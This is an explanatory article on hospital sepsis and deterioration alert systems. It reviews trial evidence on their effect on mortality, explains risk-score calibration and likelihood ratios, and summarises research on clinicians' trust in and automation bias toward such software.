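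Suppose 200 patients with sepsis set off an alert, half on well-staffed wards and half on short-staffed ones. Suppose also that 10% die on the well-staffed wards and 20% on the short-staffed ones, and that answering the alert doesn't affect who survives.

| | Answered promptly | Deaths | Not answered promptly | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Short-staffed wards | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
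| All | 100 | 12 | 100 | 18 |

Mortality is 12% among patients whose alerts were answered promptly and 18% among the rest. The alert appears to prevent a third of deaths even though it is useless, because wards with enough staff tend both to answer alerts promptly and to have fewer deaths.

Patients also differ in how easy their sepsis is to recognise. A clinician will quickly confirm sepsis in a man with a fever and an infected wound, but may hesitate over an elderly woman whose only symptom is confusion. Her sepsis might be harder to treat however early someone recognised it, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of a quick response. If clinicians instead respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Researchers can adjust for age, illness and test results, but medical records seldom show how obvious the diagnosis was or how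 busy the clinician was. Taj and colleagues rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias for this reason.

One of the COMPOSER results has the same weakness. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse had answered that they would notify the physician immediately. Notifying the physician may have sped up treatment, but nurses may also have chosen that answer for the patients who were most obviously ill. The study's main result avoids this problem because it includes all 6,217 patients with sepsis, whatever the nurse did. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model of earlier trends predicted (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5).

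Kaiser's researchers also included patients regardless of how staff responded. They introduced the programme at one hospital after another and compared all patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals where it was running (15,487 hospitalisations) with those who crossed it where it had not started (28,462). The adjusted relative risk of death within 30 days was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or about three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. This 2020 study is still among the best non-randomised studies. Its main weakness is that the hospitals did not start in random order, so those with stronger response teams or better software support may have gone first.

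### Alerts sent straight to the rapid response team

Thomas Nahass and colleagues reported on the RWJBarnabas programme in NEJM AI in 2026, studying 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals before and after the change. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) explains that the hospitals used a modified Epic Deterioration Index and sent a phone message when a patient scored above 60. The software sent no message if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

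Among patients who scored above 60, in-hospital deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams evaluated 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not surge. Although the alert went directly to the team, it still did not evaluate more than six in ten high-risk patients.

The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82, an 18% reduction in the odds. Pennic calls this an 18% reduction in mortality, which overstates the change because death was common among these patients. At a starting risk of 23.1%, an odds ratio of 0.82 gives a risk of about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. This is a relative reduction of about 14%. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.76, so differences between the patients in the two periods explain part of the unadjusted drop.

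The extra team visits alone probably cannot account for the rest. The team evaluated 122 more patients per 1,000, and the visits would have had to save 27% of them to prevent 33 deaths. That is more than the share of high-risk patients who died before the programme began. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway may have helped, as may changes unrelated to the team. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and team notifications.

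The death rate of patients who scored just below the threshold would be a useful check, because the software did not call the team for them. If better staffing, milder illness or the end of the pandemic had lowered deaths throughout the hospitals, these patients' death rate should have fallen too. If it had stayed the same, a general improvement would be a less likely explanation.

Even that would not rule out improvements that mainly helped the sickest patients. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* reports that, by June 2024, RWJBarnabas had also added a sepsis alert and begun reviewing patient deaths. Both are more likely to help a patient who scores 70 than one who scores 55. Patients below the threshold also die less often, so a fall in their death rate would be harder to see.

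The programme could also have changed who counted as high risk. The index uses vital signs and nursing assessments, so if staff began to measure patients more often, they would catch more brief spikes above 60. Some of the additional patients would be less ill than those who crossed the threshold before, so mortality in the group would fall even if the programme saved no one. Risk adjustment can correct for this only to the extent that the difference in illness appears in the recorded data. A before-and-after study has no comparison group of patients from the same months whose alerts were hidden from staff, so it cannot show what would have happened without the programme.

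*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, February 2026) examined sepsis alerts at four English hospital trusts. In a simple before-and-after comparison, deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four trusts. Once the researchers allowed for the mix of patients and for trends that had begun before the alerts, only one trust had a statistically significant fall linked to the alerts.

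A very large effect can be a reason to doubt a result. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, compares deaths after a health system began showing clinicians the Epic sepsis model's scores with the number researchers predicted without the scores. Mortality among all inpatients was 1.21% instead of the expected 1.82%, or about six fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. If about 40 of those 1,000 stays involved sepsis, the alert would have had to prevent six deaths among those 40 to explain the difference. The period with visible scores ran only from late August to late December 2024, while the earlier period covered more than a year, including a full winter. Antibiotic use also fell, which is at least evidence against a large increase in unnecessary treatment.

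Stanford's study of the Deterioration Index made better use of the alert threshold by comparing patients just above and just below it. A patient who scores 66 is much like one who scores 64, but only the first sets off an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 65 is probably an effect of the alert. The study, by Gallo and colleagues, found fewer escalations in care among patients just above the threshold. This design provides little evidence about patients who score far from the threshold, such as those at 90. Escalation is also an ambiguous outcome, because Stanford counted a rapid response call as a sign that a patient had got worse, whereas RWJBarnabas aimed to increase the number of calls.

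### Randomised trials before CONCERN

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested two routes for delivering alerts more than a decade ago. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) describes software that sent alerts by text page to the nurse manager on eight general wards. The algorithm identified high-risk patients well. Among patients who crossed its threshold, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But patients whose alerts reached a nurse manager were as likely to die or move to intensive care as patients whose alerts did not.

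The hospital then sent the alerts to its rapid response team. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), a study of 571 patients, 7.3% died when the team received the alerts and 7.7% when it did not. Transfers to intensive care were also similar, although patients in the alert group went home about a day sooner. With so few patients, the confidence interval for the odds of death ran from about half to 1.8 times those in the control group, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the one at RWJBarnabas.

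In a 2021 trial by Wilson and colleagues, alerts were followed by more deaths at some hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 inpatients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, at six US hospitals to usual care or to a pop-up that alerted their clinicians to the injury. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had worse kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients died in the alert group and 8.6% in the usual-care group.

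Those two hospitals contributed only 765 patients, so chance may have enlarged the gap, and the trial did not establish what caused it. Acute kidney injury has no single treatment that a clinician can start on seeing the alert. Extra fluids help some patients and harm others, and stopping a drug that strains the kidneys may leave another illness untreated. Clinicians at a hospital with fewer specialists could find it harder to choose correctly.

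### CONCERN: an icon and no instructions

In the CONCERN trial, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States to show the coloured icon or to continue as usual. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems between 2020 and 2022 and included 60,893 hospital encounters. The hospitals kept the same rules for escalating care in both groups.

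At any given time in hospital, patients on units with the icon had about a 36% lower risk of dying (adjusted hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. Average stays were about 15 hours shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which could mean that staff moved patients while there was still time to help them.

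The true reduction in deaths may be smaller than 36%, because the trial's analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, so an alert that causes more transfers will reduce the number of recorded deaths even if just as many patients die. This probably does not explain the whole result. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers, so nearly all of the additional transferred patients would have had to die to cancel the benefit.

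The absolute figures are also skewed because, by chance, 12 of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the 37 units with the icon. More patients die in intensive care, which raises the usual-care figure. The hazard ratio is adjusted for this, but the raw percentages and the figure of one in 250 are not.

CONCERN also excluded patients with orders not to resuscitate or intubate, so its results do not apply to many of the frailest people on a ward. Nurses on all the units knew from their own observations which patients worried them. If the icon helped, it probably did so by making that worry visible to colleagues. In a hospital where nurses document less, the icon would have less information to display.

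### SCREEN: a simple rule and a required answer

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia tested a sepsis alert that didn't use machine learning. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

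In the trial's stepped-wedge design, all wards began with the alert running silently, then groups of wards switched to visible alerts in random order until every ward had them. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* summarises the results for 60,055 patients on 43 wards in five hospitals, from October 2019 to July 2021. In-hospital mortality by day 90 was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

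The two results can differ so much because visible alerts came later, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Of the patients with visible alerts, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. Adjusting for date and ward was necessary, but it makes the whole benefit depend on whether the statistical model correctly estimates how many patients would have died in those months without the alert.

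Changes in treatment were modest for a benefit of this size. The reported effect, one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, corresponds to about 143 deaths avoided. Only 4,299 patients on the wards with visible alerts triggered an alert, so the alerts would have had to save about three in every 100 of them. Among patients who met the alert rule, those with visible alerts were more likely to receive fluids within 12 hours (14.4% against 6.8%) and to start new antibiotics during the ward stay (80.8% against 72.2%). *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* suggests that nurses and doctors may also have communicated better after an alert, which the records would not show.

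Some outcomes were worse with visible alerts. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest were 24% more likely after adjustment, new dialysis or similar kidney treatment was 20% more likely, and infection with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotic use, was 30% more likely. The rise in emergency calls may not mean more cardiac arrests, since staff can call before a heart stops. But greater antibiotic use could explain the rise in *C. difficile* infections, and a hospital that adopts the alert should monitor both.

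### Faster antibiotics in the emergency department

Two smaller trials measured how fast patients with sepsis received antibiotics. In one, published in 2024, researchers at a hospital in Thailand randomly assigned emergency department shifts to a machine-learning alert on a shared staff display or to a conventional alert based on fixed rules. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour with the machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% with the conventional one. The median times were 46 and 50 minutes. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about deaths, and staff knew which alert was in use.

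In a US trial published in 2022 by Tarabichi and colleagues, the emergency physician saw a non-interruptive flag in the record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours among 598 patients. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The pharmacist could help prepare the drug while the physician was busy, but the trial did not test the flag and the message separately. Taj and colleagues judged the trial to be at low risk of bias.

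The gains may have differed so much because the initial waits for antibiotics were different. Patients at the US hospital waited three hours, while Thai patients with the old alert already received antibiotics in under an hour, so a better alert could save them only a few minutes.

Pooled results are less encouraging. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised trials with 3,409 patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.60 to 1.18) included no effect and some harm. In the four trials that reported antibiotic timing, patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner with an alert. The paper concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening for sepsis. Its search ended in June 2024, before the SCREEN results appeared.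 Adding SCREEN would strengthen the case for alerts because it has about 18 times as many patients, although most of them never had sepsis. The doubts about SCREEN's adjustment would remain.

### Does the model or the response make the difference?

An alert saves a life only if several things happen in turn. The software has to flag a patient who is deteriorating, staff must not already know, someone has to act sooner because of the alert, and acting sooner has to help. For a group of patients,

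deaths avoided = *D* × *s* × *u* × *r* × *e*

where *D* is the number who deteriorate, *s* the model's sensitivity, *u* the share of flagged patients whom staff had not yet recognised, *r* the share of those who get earlier treatment because of the alert, and *e* the reduction in their risk of death.

In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 ward patients deteriorate and the software flags 24 of them. Suppose staff had missed 12 of those 24, the alert leads to earlier treatment for half of the 12, and earlier treatment lowers their risk of death by ten percentage points. The alert would then prevent 0.6 deaths. A better model that flagged 80% of deteriorating patients would prevent 0.8. Keeping the old model but getting earlier treatment to three-quarters of the missed patients would prevent 0.9. Neither improvement helps if staff already know about every patient, or if the alert goes to someone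 who cannot act.

The first Barnes-Jewish trial supports the view that the response to an alert matters most. Its algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk patients, but alerting a nurse manager did not change outcomes. SCREEN also supports this view, because a crude rule with alerts that staff had to answer was followed by fewer deaths after adjustment. Honeyford and colleagues found that staff used alerts more effectively where an emergency outreach team was available day and night and where alerts did not compete with several other systems. Those findings came from interviews and focus groups, so they show what staff thought had helped.

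CONCERN is hard to explain this way because no one had to respond and the escalation rules stayed the same. Rossetti and colleagues say the model can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems. If so, the information alone may have been enough, because staff had several shifts to act on it. The Thai trial also suggests that a better model helps, since both groups had an alert and patients in the group with the more accurate one were treated faster. However, the shared display may also have made the new alert easier to notice than the old one, so the faster treatment may not be due to accuracy alone.

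The clearest randomised evidence that alerting physicians can save lives comes from a trial of software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes the trial, which involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. The software warned the physician if it predicted a high risk of death from a patient's ECG. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The benefit was concentrated among patients whose ECG the software had classed as high risk. Among these patients, the hazard of death was 31% lower in the alert group (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%).

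Physicians can read an ECG, but they may not see the pattern that the software uses, so they probably learned something new from the warning. Sepsis alerts often give staff no new information. The first Epic sepsis model did little better than chance before anyone had ordered a blood culture, so many of its correct alerts concerned patients whom staff already suspected of having an infection. In the formula, such a model has a high *s* and a low *u*. Standard accuracy measures cover only *s*, which is one reason a model can do well in validation and still fail to help patients.

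Even an alert that gives doctors new information helps only if someone acts on it. In another Taiwanese trial, which Taj and colleagues rated at high risk of bias, software warned physicians who were not heart specialists that a patient's heart might be pumping weakly. Doctors diagnosed more weak hearts, and a later analysis attributed the increase to more referrals to cardiologists. Deaths within 30 days did not change. A hospital could separate the effects of a model's accuracy and the response to its alerts by randomly assigning wards to one of two models and, independently, to one of two responses, such as an icon or a call to the rapid response team. If the better model helped only on wards where the team came, the effect of accuracy would depend on the response, as the formula assumes.

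## What it means to trust a risk score the right amount

Researchers use the word "calibration" for both risk scores and the trust people place in them. A score is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 20% develop sepsis. Caregivers' trust is calibrated if they rely on the software as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. Caregivers can trust a well-calibrated score too much or too little, and they can trust a poorly calibrated one the right amount.

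### Checking predicted risks against outcomes

To check a score's calibration, a hospital sorts past patients into groups by predicted risk and counts how many in each group had the event. A calibration plot shows the predicted risk of each group on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the score is well calibrated. Points above the diagonal mean the model underestimates risk, and points below mean it overestimates it (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*). The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by group size.

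The calibration slope and intercept describe the kind of error. An analyst fits the equation

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

where the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A perfectly calibrated score has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, the model overestimates everyone's risk, which can happen when a hospital has fewer cases than the hospitals that supplied the training data. With an intercept of −0.69, the true odds are half the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20% is really 11%.

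A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of 67%, and a predicted risk of 2% to an actual risk of 12.5%. The error at the low end may do more harm, because a nurse has little reason to check on a patient whose predicted risk is 2%. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher point out in *Before the Clinic* (2025) that clinicians cannot set sensible thresholds for action if predicted risks are systematically too high or too low.

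Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave the ranking and the area under the curve unchanged, but the predictions would no longer match the outcomes. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be well calibrated overall but useless for deciding whom to see first. A score can also be right on average while being too high for one group and too low for another. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk for 100 younger patients, of whom five deteriorate, and for 100 older patients, of whom 15 do. A calibration plot for all 200 patients would show no error.

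Many risk scores are point totals, not probabilities. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the typical bedside score as a checklist that gives one point for each rule a patient meets. The paper's checklist for predicting death in people with cystic fibrosis has four rules. Two points count as high risk, but they do not mean a 50% chance of dying. One rule is lung function at or below 50% of the expected value, and another is at or below 30%, so any patient who meets the stricter rule gets two points.

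The same mistake is easier to make with a score from 0 to 100, such as the Epic Deterioration Index, where a score of 65 does not mean a 65% risk. Stanford's alert avoids the problem by showing staff the risk instead of the score. A risk figure like this applies only to the event and time window the hospital used to calculate it, and it can become inaccurate when the mix of patients changes.

### Accurate probabilities and unchanged decisions

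Nizri and colleagues tested whether people make better use of a model when its probabilities are accurate. They recruited 325 online workers in the United States for two experiments. In one, participants saw a rain forecast and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, they played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Each person worked through 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

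Some participants saw a neural network's original, poorly calibrated predictions, and others saw its recalibrated predictions. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But participants' decisions followed the recalibrated predictions no more closely than the original ones. With only 30 or 35 people per version, the experiments could have missed a small improvement.

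Another version deliberately displayed inaccurate probabilities. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low probabilities as higher. If they respond to "90%" as though it meant 80%, software can show 90% when the true chance is 80%. When Nizri and colleagues adjusted the recalibrated predictions in this way, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely. But this doesn't always make the decisions better. For example, a doctor who combined an inflated risk with her own findings would overestimate the danger.

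### Trust, misuse and disuse

The standard account of calibrated trust comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person could be harmed. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but reliance is a behaviour that also depends on their workload, the effort involved and their confidence in their own judgement. A nurse may trust a sepsis alert but be unable to leave another patient to respond to it.

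Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call it misuse when people rely on automation too much and disuse when they neglect automation that could help them. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See's example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have improved their work.

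According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because whoever set the threshold did not consider how rare the condition was. False alerts can then far outnumber true ones, as with the Tufts sepsis alerts, which had about six false alerts for every true one. But giving such an alert little weight is not necessarily disuse. If the alert is weak evidence, it warrants only a small response.

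Average trust can be right while trust in particular alerts is wrong, so Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when reliability changes. Specificity is how well trust matches a particular function of the software, or its reliability at a particular time. In Karen Nanji's hospital study, prescribers were nearly always right to override duplicate-drug warnings and nearly always wrong to override kidney warnings. A prescriber who trusted both kinds of warning equally would be wrong about at least one. A deterioration score also deserves more trust just after a nurse has measured the patient's breathing than four hours later.

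Lee and See write that people can base their trust in automation on how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Performance is hard to judge on the job when the events being predicted are rare. Nurses using the COMPOSER sepsis model, for instance, would see true alerts too seldom to notice whether the model had improved or got worse.

Doctors can also easily misunderstand what a risk score was designed to do. A doctor who assumed that version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was built to find the cases clinicians miss would trust it too much, even if she knew its overall accuracy.

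### Acting on alerts and relaxing without them

Trust in an alert system involves two decisions, because the absence of an alert also gives information. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) uses "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" for taking no precautions because there is no warning. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's second term. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested that compliance and reliance might be separate forms of trust.

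In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they lower the PPV. Missed events should reduce only reliance on silence, because they lower the negative predictive value, which is the chance that a patient without an alert is safe. A nurse should hesitate before acting on an alert that is often false, and she should keep checking unflagged patients if the software often misses events.

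In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge for failures. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

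As the theory predicts, misses did not affect compliance. Students took an average of 0.37 seconds to respond to a true alarm with the system that missed failures and 0.41 seconds with the perfect system. With the system that gave false alarms, they took 1.69 seconds, probably because they checked the gauge first.

False alarms also made students rely less on the system's silence, which the theory does not predict. The false-alarm system never missed a failure, so when it was silent, the students could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the target. But even in trials when no alarm sounded, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is faulty. The many alarms may also have disrupted the main task, or students may have kept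 checking the gauge to be ready for the next alarm.

A later experiment made both kinds of error equally visible. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images. A red cue meant the digit was probably there, and a green cue meant it probably was not. After each image, the students learned whether they had been right. They complied with the red cue about equally often whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, they stopped relying on the green cue, although it was still right 90% of the time.

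Simple visibility cannot explain that result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them unwilling to relax. They also cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance on silence, while compliance with alarms fell only after a larger drop in alarm accuracy. The evidence therefore supports half of the theory, since misses mainly reduce reliance on silence but false alarms reduce both reliance and compliance.

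These experiments used students, and half of all trials contained a failure or a target. On a ward, most patients are safe whatever the software does, so a high negative predictive value can be misleading. In Stanford's test of the Deterioration Index, about 98% of stays without an alert passed without an emergency call or unplanned move to intensive care, compared with 97.6% of all stays. The absence of an alert lowered the risk only from about 2.4% to 2.0%. If false alerts made nurses there less willing to rely on the absence of an alert, that loss of trust would not harm patients, although it could take up the nurses' time.

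### Combining the score with the bedside

A clinician who receives an alert usually has other evidence as well, and probability theory gives a rule for combining the two. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its frequency in patients with the condition divided by its frequency in patients without it. Multiplying the odds of the condition before the finding by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

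At Tufts, the sepsis alert had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, so the likelihood ratio was 0.62 ÷ (1 − 0.876), or 5, for patients with an alert and (1 − 0.62) ÷ 0.876, or 0.43, for patients without one. Suppose a clinician then examines the patient, and a reassuring examination has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 while a worrying one has a ratio of 5.

| Evidence | Calculation of odds | Chance of sepsis |
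|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 ÷ 0.967 = 0.034 | 3.3% |
| No alert | 0.034 × 0.43 = 0.015 | 1.5% |
| Alert | 0.034 × 5 = 0.17 | about 14.5% |
| Alert and reassuring examination | 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034 | 3.3% |
| Alert and worrying examination | 0.17 × 5 = 0.85 | 46% |

The reassuring examination offsets the alert and returns the patient to average risk. A doctor who then decides against antibiotics has taken full account of the alert, although the record will show an override. The worrying examination alone would have raised the risk to only about 14.5%, but combined with the alert it raises the risk to nearly 50%.

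The same arithmetic shows how much an alert should change a clinician's behaviour. Suppose antibiotics are worth starting when the chance of sepsis reaches 30%, or odds of 0.43. Without the software, the bedside evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 13 to justify treatment. With the software, the required ratio falls to 2.5 after an alert and rises to about 29 if there is no alert. Clinicians rely on the alert too much if they treat every patient who has one, and ignore it if they still wait for a ratio of 13.

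### When the score and the clinician use the same evidence

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the alert and the examination is correct only if the examination's ratio compares patients with and without sepsis who all have an alert. The ratio for patients in general will often be too high, because the software may have already used the signs that worried the clinician.

Suppose clinicians are worried about 75% of all patients with sepsis and 15% of all those without it, which gives the ratio of 5 used above. Among patients with an alert, however, they are worried about 90% of those with sepsis and 60% of those without it, because the fast pulse that set off many of the false alerts also worries clinicians. The ratio for these patients is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. A worrying examination then raises the chance of sepsis from about 14.5% to 20%, rather than to the 46% that a ratio of 5 would give.

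The overlap is greatest when the model uses the clinician's own actions as inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture. The order raises the score, and an alert appears 15 minutes later. If the order alone caused the alert, it gives the doctor no new information, and its likelihood ratio for her is 1. She may still take it as independent confirmation and become more certain than her evidence justifies. Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model carried this risk. Deterioration scores that use nursing assessments can carry it too, because a nurse's worry can raise the score she later reads.

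Double counting can also lead a clinician to underestimate risk. If the software has already used a patient's normal blood pressure and still produces a high score, the clinician should not lower the risk estimate again for that reading.

The most useful evidence for checking a risk score is evidence the software does not have. A nurse may notice mottled skin, hear from a daughter that her father is unusually confused, or count the patient's breaths and get a different number from the one in the record. To judge whether the score already reflects a finding, clinicians need to know which data it uses and how old those data are. This is one practical reason to tell them how the software works.

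### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Two measures help show whether people are right to follow a risk score. Both require a person to make a judgement alone, see the software's advice, and then make a final decision. The first is how often people adopt correct advice after an initial error, and the second is how often they keep a correct judgement when the advice is wrong. Both are better measures than how often people follow the score, which does not show whether they were right to follow it.

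Suppose two doctors each review 200 patient records and decide whether each patient has sepsis. For each doctor, the software's advice matches the doctor's first judgement in 130 cases, and the doctor keeps that judgement. In the 70 cases where they differ, the software is right in 40 and the doctor in 30.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts correct advice after an initial error | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
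| Keeps a correct judgement against wrong advice | 12 of 30 (40%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Errors corrected | 32 | 16 |
| New errors | 18 | 3 |
| Net improvement | 14 | 13 |

The software helps both doctors almost equally, but Doctor A follows too much wrong advice and Doctor B rejects too much correct advice. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, and the two doctors would need different training.

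The sum of the two percentages also shows how well a doctor can tell good advice from bad. A doctor who decided by coin toss whether to follow advice would score about 50% on both measures, and one who always followed it would score 100% and 0%, so each would total about 100. Doctor A's total is 120 and Doctor B's is 130, so Doctor B is somewhat better at telling correct advice from incorrect, even though Doctor A gets one more answer right.

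These measures work better in experiments than on wards. Clinicians rarely record a judgement before an alert appears, and treatment can prevent the event that would have proved the alert right. A probability is also not simply right or wrong. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% stays well, both the prediction and the decision to check on the patient may still have been sound. A missed case of sepsis and an unnecessary treatment also count as equal errors unless researchers report them separately.

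*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a method that avoids some of these problems. It estimates how much evidence people require before they decide that something is wrong, and how far an alert or its absence shifts that requirement. If the requirement doesn't shift, the software had no influence. Comparing the shift with the best possible one shows whether people relied on the software too much or too little. In the antibiotics example, an alert should lower the required likelihood ratio from 13 to 2.5, so a doctor who lowered it only to 8 would be relying on the alert too little.

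Researchers also need to know what people would have done without the software. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* credits this point to *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders*, which applied Meyer's distinction to doctors. A nurse who calls a physician after an alert has not really complied with it if she would have called anyway.

Asking people how far they trust the software is a poor substitute for these measures, though it is much easier. In the rain and loan experiments, participants' decisions followed some versions of the model more closely than others, but they gave similar trust ratings to every version except one whose predictions had no connection with the outcomes.

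In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with medical software. They showed 418 people in the UK, none of them recruited as clinicians, a model's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable (correlations of 0.87 to 0.93), and the researchers found no evidence that trust matched the model's performance better as participants gained experience.

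Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the model was more accurate in some sets than in others. Which set they saw explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings for individual cases, but only 0.2% of the variation in a general trust questionnaire completed at the end. People's general tendency to trust AI, measured before they saw the model, predicted their questionnaire answers much better than the set did. The study did not measure whether anyone would have acted on the predictions.

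People's questionnaire answers can even suggest the opposite of how they behave. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale meant to identify people who are too complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores.

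## How clinicians over-trust and under-trust software

Questionnaires predict behavior poorly, so researchers often study trust by showing clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and recording their decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what software fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of discounting good advice.

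### Errors of commission and omission

Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by diagnosing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) because software flagged a harmless branch. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

A wrong answer alone doesn't prove an error of commission or omission caused by the software, because the clinician might have made the same mistake without it. To isolate errors of commission, researchers must compare each clinician's judgement of the same case with and without the wrong advice. To isolate errors of omission, they must compare how often clinicians find a real problem that the software misses when it is on and when it is off.

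*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured commission errors, in which clinicians follow incorrect software advice. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With nine readers in three groups, a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

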